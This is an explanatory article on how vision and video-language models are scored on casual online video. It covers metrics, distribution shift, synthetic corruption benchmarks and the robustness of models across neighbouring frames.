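# Testing vision models on casual and uncontrolled online video

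## What online video is like as test data

A vision model is a program that takes in images or video and outputs a description of what they show, such as the name of an object, a box around it, or an answer to a question. Developers train and test most of these models on pictures and clips that somebody selected and labelled. Much of the video that the models later process comes from people who filmed it casually, edited it, compressed it and posted it without labels. Researchers measure how accuracy changes on such video in several ways, and what a user can conclude depends heavily on the method.

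During a football match in Scotland on 24 October 2020, an automatic camera mistook a linesman's bald head for the ball. Inverness Caledonian Thistle was playing Ayr United while the pandemic kept fans out of the stadium. The club streamed the game with a camera that follows the ball without a human operator, according to Digital Trends' *A.I. fail as robot TV camera follows bald head*. The camera tracked the linesman's head on and off during the match, and supporters who missed some of the action complained on social media, as STV News' *Camera confuses linesman’s bald head for ball during match* (2020) reported. Pixellot, the maker of the camera, blamed the resemblance between head and ball. The company also said that the camera angle made the head appear to be inside the pitch and that the match ball was yellow, according to Forziati (2020) in *AI’s Confusion Over a Bald Head*.

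Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, cite the match as an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is tested or used on. That is plausible but unconfirmed, because Pixellot did not describe the training video in its explanation. A model can also make this kind of error on footage just like its training footage. The word "intermittently" in the STV News report is too vague to give an error rate. Measuring the model's performance would require a defined task, a score and a set of clips.

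### What the models output and how researchers score it

Researchers score a model on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they reserve for scoring and keep out of training. The simplest task is classification, in which the model picks one name from a fixed list for a whole image. Action recognition is classification of a clip, a short continuous piece of video that serves as one test item. Kinetics-400, for instance, covers 400 actions in clips of about ten seconds. The usual score for both tasks is accuracy, the share of test items that the model gets right. A model that names the action correctly in 80 out of 100 clips has an accuracy of 80%. Researchers also use accuracy for question answering when the test offers a fixed choice of answers. This task requires a video-language model, which takes video and text ("How many people get off the bus?") and answers in text.

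Some systems output a number instead of a name. A deepfake detector, for example, scores how likely each clip is to be fake, and whoever runs it picks the cut-off. AUC (the area under the ROC curve) measures how well the detector ranks clips, regardless of the cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive item (here, a fake) scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine clips score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four fake-genuine pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

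For each frame, an object detector outputs boxes, each with a class name and a confidence. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) sets out how to calculate the standard score, mean average precision (mAP). A box can count as correct only if it overlaps a true object's box enough. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the older PASCAL VOC tests require more than 50%. One then goes through the boxes for a class from most to least confident, recording at each step the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after each dip is raised to the best precision at any higher recall. mAP is the mean of average precision over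 all classes.

Suppose the test set holds two dogs and the detector outputs three dog boxes, of which the most and the least confident are right. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and two thirds beyond that, so the average precision for dogs is 0.83. If cats get 0.5, the mAP is 0.67. The score also depends on the overlap threshold. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains the two common labels: mAP@50 uses only a 50% threshold, and mAP@50:95 averages over thresholds from 50% to 95%. The same detector can score quite differently on the two.

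Segmentation replaces the box with a mask, the exact set of pixels belonging to an object. In the usual video version, the model receives the object's mask for the first frame and must output one for every later frame, so it has to track the object as well as outline it. Pont-Tuset, Perazzi and colleagues ranked entries to a public contest by the mean of two numbers, J and F, in *The 2017 DAVIS Challenge on Video Object Segmentation* (2017). J is intersection over union again, this time on pixels. If the true and predicted masks have 100 pixels each and share 80, J is 80/120, or 0.67. F compares the outlines by combining precision and recall for boundary pixels. If 90% of the predicted outline matches the true one and the prediction recovers 60% of the true outline, F is 0.72. The combined J&F score is then 0.69.

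Both numbers are averages over frames, which has an odd consequence for video in which things come and go. On a frame where the object is absent, an empty mask earns full marks and one stray pixel earns nothing. Hong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3*, split the score accordingly:

J&F = τ · p₁ · s + (1 − τ) · p₀

Here τ is the share of frames in which the object is visible. Of those frames, p₁ is the share for which the model outputs any mask, and s is the average quality of those masks. Of the frames without the object, p₀ is the share that the model correctly leaves empty. A program that never outputs a mask therefore scores 1 − τ. On clips where the object was visible about a fifth of the time, that program scored 80.0 out of 100, while SAM 3, one of the strongest segmentation models tested, scored 78.7. By the formula, about 15 of SAM 3's points came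 from outlining the object and about 64 from leaving frames empty. At 40% visibility, SAM 3 scored 84.4 and the program that never outputs a mask scored 59.9.

Hong and colleagues propose measuring overlap over the whole video as a single volume, which gives the empty program a score of zero. J&F is still widely used, however. According to the *LSVOS 2025 Challenge Report* (2025), it decided the rankings in two tracks of that year's contest, while a third track used a variant from *MOSEv2* (2025) that adjusts the boundary tolerance to the object's size.

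### Three forms of distribution shift

Researchers long used inconsistent terms for dataset shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed a common definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Shift is present when the joint distribution P(x, y) differs between training and test, where x is the input (a clip, say) and y is its correct label.

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same, as when a model trained on photographs is given video frames. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested twelve kinds of image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on frames from YouTube without further training. Accuracy fell by 27% on average. This drop combines the effects of all the differences between the two collections,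 so it cannot be attributed specifically to blur or camera work.

Class frequencies may change while each class still looks the same, which is known as prior probability shift or label shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a model trained on 1,000 images for each of 1,000 categories, then used where some categories are far more common than others. With video, a model might flag 90% of clips showing a car crash and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. If half the clips in a test set show crashes, 90% of the model's alarms are right. If one clip in a thousand shows a crash, fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. The model's accuracy is 90% in both settings, so the difference would not show up in accuracy alone.

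The meaning of the labels may also change (concept shift). The DAVIS contest changed it deliberately between 2016 and 2017. In 2016, the object to segment was the main thing in the scene with its own distinctive motion. For 2017, Pont-Tuset and colleagues kept people and their clothes together but separated anything a person carries and could easily put down, such as bags, skis or skateboards. On the same footage, a mask covering skier and skis as one object would fit the 2016 rule but not the 2017 one. The definition also has a large effect on scores. The winning entry got 69.9 with objects kept apart and 82.4 when they rescored it with all objects merged into one foreground.

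These definitions let one factor vary at a time, but moving from selected photographs to posted video will often change several. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both the inputs and their relation to the labels change, because they considered these impossible to solve at the time. Even when only one factor changes, some assumption is unavoidable. Dive into Deep Learning points out that if the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight and the pictures stayed the same, nothing in the unlabelled pictures could reveal the swap.

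### How posted video differs from selected photographs

Some of the differences come from the person holding the camera. A hand-held phone shakes, and fast movement smears the frame. Dim rooms add noise. Framing varies, so the subject may be half out of the picture or much too close. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups where the face filled the image, because the training set had none. Schiappa and colleagues imitate many of these faults in software, along with tilted cameras and frames frozen by buffering.

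The subject of a photograph is usually visible, but in a video it may pass behind a bus, leave the frame and come back. Older test sets contain little of this. Hong and colleagues found that the target is visible in 99% of frames in the DAVIS 2017 test clips, which last 2.8 seconds on average. In MOSEv2, a segmentation dataset from 2025, the target is visible in 76% of frames, and the clips last roughly 26 seconds. MOSEv2 also includes rain, snow, low light and sequences of several shots, according to the *2nd Place Report of MOSEv2 Challenge 2025* (2025). Cuts between shots are difficult for any model that looks for an object near its last position, because that position doesn't help locate the object after a cut.

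Online video changes between filming and viewing. People add captions, stickers and logos, which cover part of the scene and can also reveal the answer to a model that reads text. Phones compress video when recording, editing apps may compress it again, and platforms compress each upload, including reposts of downloaded clips. Each round of lossy compression discards detail, so two copies of the same clip can differ a good deal in quality.

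The events that matter most to a user, such as a fall or a crash, may be very rare. If one clip in a thousand showed such an event, a random sample of 2,000 clips would contain about two. Posted videos also have no checked labels, and uploaders' titles are a poor substitute. There is no public list of everything on a platform from which to draw at random, so researchers use search boxes and existing collections instead. They usually cannot work out how likely a given video was to be included in the sample.

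### Someone always chose the clips

A scored test set is always partly curated, even when its clips come straight from the web, because somebody has to decide where to look, what to discard and what counts as a right answer. Hong and colleagues filtered heavily for their test set. They started with 160,000 videos from YFCC100M, a large public collection of user-made media. Software removed videos shorter than 20 seconds, those with little motion and those dominated by one object, which left about 5,000. People then removed edits made of several clips, slideshows, infographics, animations and targets that were too easy, and picked objects that disappear and reappear. They kept 133 videos, fewer than one in a thousand, and added 67 from elsewhere. These choices were sensible for a set meant to expose a flaw in a score, but they also removed much of what makes online video distinctive.

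The YouTube frames that Gu and colleagues used were also selected. They come from a collection of about 210,000 videos in 24 classes, whose makers chose segments that show objects in natural settings without editing or post-processing. Schiappa and colleagues instead searched for unusual versions of known actions when they built UCF101-DS, a set of 4,708 real clips. They grouped the clips by whether the style, lighting, scenery, actor or obstructed view made them unusual. The set therefore includes edited or odd footage, in whatever proportion the searches returned it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call the general problem sample selection bias, meaning that the collection method favours some examples over others, and they treat it as a cause of shift. Readers therefore learn rather little from the common description "in the wild" until they know the search terms, exclusions and class definitions.

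### What a test can be for

How much the choice of footage matters depends on what the tester wants to find out. A tester might want to know whether a model can handle a particular change. For the football camera, they could take footage in which it follows a white ball, recolour the ball yellow, and compare the results. Since only the colour differs, any drop in performance comes from that change. The result applies only to that change at that strength, and can't be used to estimate how often clubs play with yellow balls.

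Testers can check whether a ball-tracking model handles hard cases by searching for clips of them, such as bald officials near the touchline, white boots, or a second ball by the goal. The resulting set can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. It contains far more hard cases than an ordinary season would, because the clips were chosen for being difficult.

If the aim is to learn how often a model will be right in use, the test clips need to match the cameras, places, people, events and processing that the deployed system will encounter, in the same proportions. For a camera that clubs install at their grounds, the test set might be a random sample of minutes from a season at those grounds.

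A score from one of these tests cannot replace a score from another without extra information. Suppose a model is right on 60% of hard clips and 95% of ordinary ones. If 2% of the clips it is given are hard, it will be right about 94% of the time. If 30% are hard, it will be right less than 85% of the time. The hard test set measures the 60%, but someone has to measure the share of hard clips separately.

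## Clean clips damaged by software

The most controlled way to test a model on bad video is to take clean, labeled clips, damage a copy of each one in software, and score the model on both versions. Researchers call this damage synthetic corruption. Both versions show the same people, places and actions, so any difference in the score comes from the damage.

Testers often apply each kind of damage at five strengths, from mild to severe, to find out how much a model can tolerate. Suppose one model scores 68, 64, 60, 56 and 52 across the five levels, and another scores 78, 77, 75, 45 and 25. Both average 60, but the second is better for slightly grainy footage and much worse for video from a dark nightclub. The levels have no common unit across kinds of damage, so level 3 blur and level 3 noise may not be equally severe, even though each is the middle of its scale.

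### Kinds of damage

Schiappa and colleagues damaged clips in 18 ways, each at five levels of severity, for a total of 90 "perturbations". Four of the 18 are noise, meaning random changes to pixel values. Gaussian noise imitates a camera in low light by adding a random amount to each pixel. A wider spread of amounts makes the damage more severe. Impulse noise replaces the values of some pixels. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, as happens when a camera is out of focus, shakes, or moves quickly towards something.

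Schiappa and colleagues compressed clips with JPEG, MPEG-1 and MPEG-2. Yi, Yang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021), used the more recent H.265 format, once with a target average data rate and once with a constant quality setting. They also imitated a poor network connection by adding bit errors and dropping packets of data. Because compressed video stores many frames as changes to other frames, one damaged frame can spoil several that follow.

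Other damage changes the timing but leaves each picture intact. The software can skip frames, play them backwards, or repeat the previous frame as a buffering stream does. It can also shuffle the frames within short segments, or shuffle whole segments. To imitate camera motion, Schiappa and colleagues tilted the whole clip by one angle, tilted every frame by a different random angle, or cropped each frame at a position that jumps from one frame to the next.

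### Absolute and relative robustness

The simplest summary of a model's loss is the number of percentage points by which its accuracy falls. Schiappa and colleagues turn this into a score called absolute robustness:

absolute robustness = 1 − (clean − damaged)/100

Here "clean" and "damaged" are the model's accuracies, in per cent, on the two versions of the clips. Relative robustness divides the loss by the clean accuracy instead:

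relative robustness = 1 − (clean − damaged)/clean

Relative robustness simplifies to damaged/clean, the share of its clean accuracy that the model keeps. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has an absolute robustness of 0.80 and a relative robustness of 0.75. One that falls from 50% to 30% also has an absolute robustness of 0.80, but its relative robustness is only 0.60 because it has lost two fifths of its clean accuracy.

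Absolute and relative robustness can both mislead when reported without the accuracies behind them. Absolute robustness favors weak models. A model that gets 20% on clean clips can't score below 0.80, even if the damage makes it wrong every time. Relative robustness can also make a weaker model look better, as one of Yi and colleagues' experiments shows. They trained a small network only on foggy clips. It got 41.6% on clean clips and an average of 41.8% over twelve kinds of damage, so its relative robustness was slightly above 1. The same network trained on clean clips got 78.9% and 65.8%, a relative robustness of 0.83. Despite its higher relative robustness, the fog-trained network did worse on clean clips and on every kind of damage except fog.

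### Action recognition, 2021 to 2023

Yi and colleagues ran their main tests on half the classes of Kinetics and half the classes of Something-Something V2, a dataset of people doing simple things with everyday objects. They trained each model only on clean clips. The best model overall was TimeSformer, a transformer (a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another). Its accuracy fell from 82.2% on clean clips to 71.4% on damaged ones for Kinetics, and from 60.5% to 49.7% for Something-Something V2.

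Accuracy varied widely around those averages. On the Kinetics clips, TimeSformer scored 81.1% after a change of frame rate and 55.3% in simulated fog. It scored 75.4% when packets went missing, even though people couldn't recognise some of the frames in such clips. The surviving frames probably carried enough of the same information.

Schiappa and colleagues tested six models on all of Kinetics-400 and on two smaller action datasets, UCF101 and HMDB51. They tested four of the six on Something-Something. The ranges below run from the least to the most robust model, averaged over the five severity levels.

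| Damage | Relative robustness, Kinetics-400 (six models) | Relative robustness, Something-Something (four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.53–0.91 | 0.22–0.67 |
| Blur | 0.70–0.82 | 0.74–0.84 |
| Compression | 0.86–0.93 | 0.48–0.78 |
| Camera motion | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Frame timing and order | 0.93–0.97 | 0.48–0.78 |

The 0.84 for blur is the mean of one model's three blur scores. The published average for that model is 0.67, which must be a mistake because it is lower than all three scores.

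Models' errors on Something-Something were often concentrated in a few labels. At the fourth severity level of noise, the SlowFast model labelled a large share of the clips "Showing something next to something". Someone who used it to sort noisy footage would get too many clips in that category, and couldn't tell this from the accuracy figure alone.

Both studies found that transformers generally withstood damage better than convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across the picture. Part of the advantage came from pretraining, or training on a large dataset before the one of interest. On UCF101 with simulated camera motion, the transformer MViT had a relative robustness of 0.55 when trained from scratch and 0.89 after pretraining on Kinetics. Pretraining made hardly any difference for the convolutional network R3D, which scored 0.74 without it and 0.76 with it.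 A ranking of designs can therefore reflect differences in how the models were trained.

The studies disagree about whether larger models are more robust. Yi and colleagues concluded that robustness rises with a model's capacity and the amount of computation it needs. Schiappa and colleagues found that X3D, with 3.8 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), was about as robust as convolutional networks several times larger. They attribute the difference partly to their use of the full datasets, but the two studies also damaged the clips differently.

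### Why frame order matters on only one of the datasets

The last row of the table has the largest contrast. On Kinetics, every model kept at least 89% of its accuracy, averaged over severity levels, whether the software skipped, reversed, shuffled or froze the frames. This suggests the models recognised actions mostly from what individual frames showed. If a frame shows someone in a swimming lane, for example, the order of the frames adds little.

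Many Something-Something classes have an opposite that looks the same in any single frame. A clip of a hand opening a drawer, played backwards, shows a hand closing it. A model that detects the direction of time correctly will predict "closing", which counts as an error because the label is still "opening". Low scores are therefore expected, and the models kept between 22% and 46% of their accuracy on reversed clips. Reversing these clips can show whether a model uses the order of frames, but it breaks the rule that the label stays the same, so the drop in accuracy does not measure robustness.

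Shuffling is a fairer test, but its results are mixed. When the software shuffled frames inside segments, SlowFast kept 58% of its accuracy and TimeSformer kept 98%. When it shuffled the segments themselves, they kept 48% and 74%. Small local shuffles may preserve an action's overall direction, and TimeSformer may depend mostly on that direction. However, the 98% figure may be unreliable because TimeSformer and X3D each have exactly the same scores for shuffled frames as for skipped frames, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

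### Video-language models

*Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) applies the same design to models that answer questions about video. Its benchmark, PVRBench, has more than 9,000 videos, about 51,000 questions, and twelve kinds of simulated disturbance, covering lighting, camera motion, weather, and objects that block the view. The software fits each disturbance to the scene, for instance by estimating depth to place an obstacle in the foreground or by putting rain on the windscreen in driving videos. Unlike random noise, the effect stays consistent from frame to frame. Every model gets the same damaged copies.

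| Model | Clean accuracy | Damaged accuracy | Absolute robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 62% | 55% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 51% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 57% | 45% | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 51% | 33% | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The paper's headline figure is an accuracy drop of "up to 35%", which is the relative loss of the smallest model in the table. That model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. The paper also reports drops of up to 28% in reasoning quality. A language model such as GPT-4o scores each model's written reasoning from 0 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and use of visual evidence. VideoLLaMA2's score, for example, fell from 3.01 to 2.18. The reasoning scores are weaker evidence than the accuracy results because they depend on the scoring model's judgment, and GPT-4o was also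 one of the models under test.

Obstacles in the foreground lowered scores more than the other disturbances did. The smaller Qwen model scored 28% with a blocked view and 34% or 35% with the other disturbances. Some of that loss may be unavoidable. If a simulated lorry hides the traffic light, nobody can tell what colour it was, but the model is still scored against the original answer. Asking people to answer the same questions from the damaged clips would separate the model's failures from clips that no longer contain the answer.

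*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. Its synthetic set has 10,841 damaged samples with three questions each, ranging from basic judgements to harder reasoning. The set simulates rain, snow, night or fog in driving videos, and damage such as wet lenses, bad exposure, blur, low data rates and bit errors in videos of daily life. All 23 models tested on this set have openly available weights, and all lost accuracy, by between 7.8 and 11.4 percentage points. Qwen3.6-27B lost the least, falling from 88.1% to 80.3%. The study tested proprietary models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, only on real footage.

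The choice of robustness score changes which of two Qwen3.5 models looks better. On the damaged clips, accuracy fell by 10.4 points to 56.0% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model and by 11.3 points to 63.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model. The smaller model has higher absolute robustness (0.896 against 0.887), while the larger has higher relative robustness (0.850 against 0.843). Neither gap matters much to a user. The larger model's lead of nearly eight points in accuracy on the damaged clips matters more.

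Kinds of damage are harder to compare on GRAPE-Bench than in the older studies. Yi and colleagues applied every kind of damage to every clip, whereas GRAPE-Bench has only one damaged version of the video for each group of questions. Qwen3.6-27B scored 86.0% on clips with bit errors and 74.2% on clips with obstructed glass, but the two scores come from different clips and questions. A fair comparison requires the drop in score from the clean copies for each kind of damage.

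### Videos edited to show something else

Software can also change the content of a clip. *Ro-Bench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite video captions, changing an object, an action, the background or the visual style. A video-editing model then altered each video to match its new caption. People removed poor results, leaving about 2,100 edited videos. A language model helped write multiple-choice questions for them.

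Eight video-language models averaged 70.3% on the original videos and 52.7% on the edited ones. Scores fell most on questions about actions, by 24 points, and fell by 11.5 points on questions about whether an object was present. Changes to objects lowered scores more than changes to background or style. VideoChat2's score fell the least overall (10.3 points) and LLaVA-Next's fell the most (26.6).

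The cause of these drops is harder to identify than with blur or noise. An edited video has new content, often an unusual combination of things, and traces left by the editing model. The answer marked as correct comes from the caption, so it is wrong whenever the editing model failed to draw what the caption described. The human check should have caught many of these errors, but no published error rate shows how many remain.

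Yang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-Next on 1,328 videos edited by the same process, together with the 332 originals. Its drop shrank from 26.6 points to 4.8. They report this as a 21.73% performance increase, but the figure is the reduction in the drop, in percentage points. After training on unedited videos alone, the drop was 30.9 points, so the improvement came from the edited videos. The training may have improved the model's attention to visual detail, or it may have adapted the model to this particular editing process. The model's average on MVBench, a separate test with ordinary videos, rose from 31.6% to 44.3%, which supports the first explanation. However, the 31.6% was measured before any extra training, so some of the gain could come from the original videos and the practice with multiple-choice questions.

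### Whether the imitation is faithful

Applying results from simulated damage to real rain or a real upload assumes that the simulation resembles the real thing in the ways that matter to the model. In the study by Schiappa and colleagues, the software that adds random tilts gives each frame an unrelated angle, whereas a real hand moves the camera smoothly. On Kinetics, R3D kept 92% of its accuracy with random angles but only 67% with one fixed tilt, perhaps because some of the random angles leave the picture nearly upright. On Something-Something, SlowFast kept 10% with random angles and 76% with the fixed tilt. It is hard to tell from these results how either model would handle video from a shaky phone.

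GRAPE-Bench provides some direct evidence because it also includes driving videos shot in real rain, snow and fog and at night. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points under each simulated condition and trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points under each real one, though the scenes and questions also differed. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the simulated damage, its accuracy on the real footage rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, so the simulated damage has something in common with real bad weather. Longer training removed this gain. In one series of runs, going from half a pass through the training data to two passes raised accuracy on simulated damage from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered it on real footage from 77.8% to 75.0%. After two passes, the model was more accurate on simulated damage than before it had any training on damaged clips, but slightly less accurate on real footage.

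Social networks resize and compress uploads with their own settings, which generic MPEG-2 compression at five arbitrary levels is unlikely to reproduce. A tester can upload a few clips, download them again, and work out from the copies what resolution and compression settings the platform used. The tester can then apply those settings to thousands of labelled clips on their own computer. To check the imitation, the tester scores a model on real downloads and on imitated copies of the same clips. If the scores match, the imitation is good enough for that model and platform until the platform changes its settings.

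### Damage that a model has already seen

Yi and colleagues define corruption robustness as robustness to damage absent from the training data. They could meet that condition by training their own models on clean clips, but it is hard to meet for a model trained on material from across the web, which contains plenty of blurred, dark and heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for image models, makes this objection to the common corruptions and replaces them with newly designed ones that web-trained models are unlikely to have met.

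Training on damaged clips can raise a model's score. When Yi and colleagues trained a network on clips with shot noise (the grain that appears when little light reaches the sensor), its accuracy on that noise rose from 57.4% to 73.6%, but its average over all twelve kinds of damage fell from 65.8% to 61.4%. He, Boo and Yoon got wider benefits by rewarding a model for giving consistent answers to clean and damaged copies of a video. Their method raised the smaller Qwen2.5-VL's score from 33% to 47% on damaged PVRBench clips and from 51% to 53% on clean ones. The training used simulated weather, lighting, camera motion and obstacles, the same four groups as the test. In a separate experiment, models trained on two of the groups also did well on the other two.

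How serious the objection is depends on the claim being tested. If a model saw blurred pictures in training, blur can't show that it copes with unfamiliar damage. That exposure doesn't matter when testing whether the model can read blurred phone videos, since training on blurred pictures is a good way to learn to read them. New distortions can test unfamiliar damage, but the less they resemble anything on the web, the less a score on them predicts how the model will handle users' web video.

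### How often the damage occurs

Yi and colleagues write the quantity that they would like to know as an average over the damage that occurs in the world:

R = Σ P(c) · A(c)

P(c) is the share of footage with damage of kind c, and A(c) is the model's accuracy on it. The experiments measure A(c) but not P(c), so the published averages give equal weight to each of the twelve kinds and each of the five levels. Yi and colleagues did choose fewer kinds of noise and blur than earlier image benchmarks, to get closer to natural conditions, but that judgement only affected which kinds they included.

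The weight given to each type of clip in an average score can matter more than the choice of model. On the Kinetics clips, TimeSformer scores 82.2% on clean video, 81.1% with a changed frame rate and 55.3% in fog. If 80% of a user's clips are clean, 15% have a changed frame rate and 5% are foggy, the model will be right about 81% of the time. For a harbour camera with 30% clean clips, 10% with a changed frame rate and 60% in fog, the figure is 66%. The published average of 71.4% is about 9 points too low for the first case and 5 points too high for the second.

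Even with the right weights, the sum works only if each clip has one kind of damage. Kinetics clips come from YouTube, so the "clean" versions have already been compressed, and a video from a dark concert will be noisy, shaky and compressed at once. Yi and colleagues applied one kind of damage at a time, so their scores don't measure how much accuracy is left when a clip has several kinds.

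## Neighbouring frames of the same video

Between neighbouring frames of real footage, the camera shifts slightly, the subject moves, the focus drifts, and compression discards different details, all at once. The two frames usually look the same to a person. If a model labels the first "dog" and the second "cat", at least one label is probably wrong. Comparing neighbouring frames can therefore reveal errors without artificially damaging the video.

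Researchers call these small changes natural perturbations. They compare a model's prediction on a labelled frame, called the anchor frame, with its predictions on the frames just before and after. The main studies tested image classifiers, which process each frame separately. Newer models have replaced nearly all of these classifiers, so the scores below are out of date, but the methods work on any model that accepts frames as input.

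### Accuracy on a nearby frame

Gu and colleagues took their frames from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, which has labels for one frame per second. They divided the videos into continuous shots of a single object and picked random frames from different shots. This gave them 56,209 anchor frames across the training, validation and test sets. For each anchor, they extracted the five frames before it and the five after it at 15 frames per second, so the furthest neighbour was a third of a second away. They did not train the models on the neighbours.

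Gu and colleagues trained each of twelve network designs twice, once from scratch and once after pretraining on ImageNet photographs, for a total of 24 models. The models trained from scratch got 72.5% to 80.4% of the anchor frames right, and the pretrained models got 83.9% to 88.7%. The researchers left out the colour changes that developers often apply to training pictures, because training on a distortion would have made the later comparison with synthetic distortions unfair.

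Comparing accuracy on anchors with accuracy on neighbours would not reveal much. The anchors are random frames, so their neighbours are equally hard on average, and the two accuracies should be about the same. The study instead measures conditional accuracy, the chance that the model is right on a neighbour given that it was right on the anchor:

R = P(f(x′) = y | f(x) = y)

Here x is the anchor frame, x′ is the neighbour, f gives the model's answer, and y is the correct label. Conditional accuracy fell as the neighbours got further away in time, and it was generally higher for models that were more accurate to begin with. For the best models, the loss was about 3% within 0.3 seconds, according to Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*

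More answers change between neighbouring frames than a 3% loss suggests. Suppose a model gets 88.7% of anchors right and 3% of those answers become wrong on the neighbour, which is about 2.7 frames in every hundred. If average accuracy stays the same, another 2.7 frames must go from wrong to right. The model is wrong on only 11.3 anchors in every hundred, so it would correct about a quarter of its errors when given a frame from a moment earlier or later.

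Gu and colleagues also checked whether these failures resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to fool a model. Studies of such images often limit the change to 16 units per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. In 10,000 pairs of video frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any pixel averaged 213. Even frames that look the same could plausibly differ this much, because a pixel at the edge of a moving object can go from dark to bright. Fewer than 0.01% of the pairs in which a right answer became wrong were within the limit of 16. A model that withstands adversarial changes up to that limit may therefore still get the next frame wrong.

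Several training techniques helped particular designs, but none helped all twelve. Weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, improved the robustness of ResNet-152 by 1.2%, and a form of adversarial training improved that of MobileNet by 0.8%.

### Accuracy on the worst neighbour

Gu and colleagues did not have people check the neighbouring frames, so some of the lost accuracy could come from frames in which the object had moved out of view or turned into a blur. Shankar and colleagues built two test sets to rule this out. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 anchor frames and 30 object classes. YTBB-Robust, drawn from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, has 2,030 anchor frames and 22 classes. Each anchor comes from a different video and has up to ten neighbours on each side, taken at the video's own frame rate.

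Four trained reviewers checked 71,660 pairs of anchor and neighbouring frames. They marked a pair as dissimilar if the motion, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time, because people can miss large changes when they watch a sequence. The group then discussed every pair that a reviewer had rejected or was unsure about, and kept it only if a majority judged it similar. This left 57,897 pairs, or 81%. The reviewers also added missing labels to 834 of the 2,030 YTBB-Robust anchors.

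The score is worst-neighbour accuracy, which Shankar and colleagues call pm-k, for "plus or minus k frames":

acc(pm-k) = 1 − (1/N) · Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ), taken over all b in Nₖ(aᵢ)

N is the number of anchor frames, and Nₖ(aᵢ) is the set of accepted frames within k frames of anchor aᵢ. L is 0 if the model's answer on frame b is right and 1 if it is wrong. If the model gets any neighbour wrong, the maximum is 1 and the anchor counts as a failure. With k = 10, a model can be right on 19 of 20 neighbours and get no credit for that anchor.

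All the models lost a lot of accuracy by this standard. The table shows three of them. "Fine-tuned" means trained on ImageNet photographs and then on frames from the same video collection.

| Model | Test set | Anchor accuracy | Worst-neighbour accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs only | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 |
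| ResNet-152, fine-tuned | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
| ResNet-50, photographs only | YTBB-Robust | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | YTBB-Robust | 91.4% | 82.0% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned | YTBB-Robust | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 |

The headline result, from 45 classifiers, is a median drop of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 points on YTBB-Robust. The medians in the paper's full results tables are higher, at 17 points for the 45 models listed for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and about 15 for the 60 listed for YTBB-Robust. The 10-point figure may come from the five representative models in the main text, whose median drop on YTBB-Robust is 10.4.

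Shankar and colleagues also tested object detectors this way. They replaced each anchor frame with the neighbouring frame on which the detector had the lowest average precision, then calculated mAP on the replacements. For three detectors, mAP fell by 12.5, 14.0 and 15.7 points. When they ignored the class names and scored only the boxes, the drops were still between 10.6 and 12.4 points, so the detectors were misplacing or missing objects as well as misnaming them.

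### Why one study found 3% and the other 16 points

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Conditional accuracy is measured on a single neighbour at a given distance, while worst-neighbour accuracy uses the worst result among up to 20 neighbours.

Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of frames, and its errors are independent from frame to frame. Its average accuracy is 99%, but the chance that it gets all 20 neighbouring frames right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If a single error among the 20 counts as a failure, the same model fails about 18% of the time.

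Errors on neighbouring frames are correlated because the frames share the same object, pose, lighting and background. A model that mistakes a fox for a dog in one frame will probably make the same mistake in the next. The fine-tuned ResNet-152 classified 84.8% of the anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust correctly. If its errors were independent at that rate, it would get all 20 neighbours right only 4% of the time. If its answer never changed within a video, its worst-neighbour accuracy would also be 84.8%. The actual figure was 70.2%, much closer to 84.8% than to 4%.

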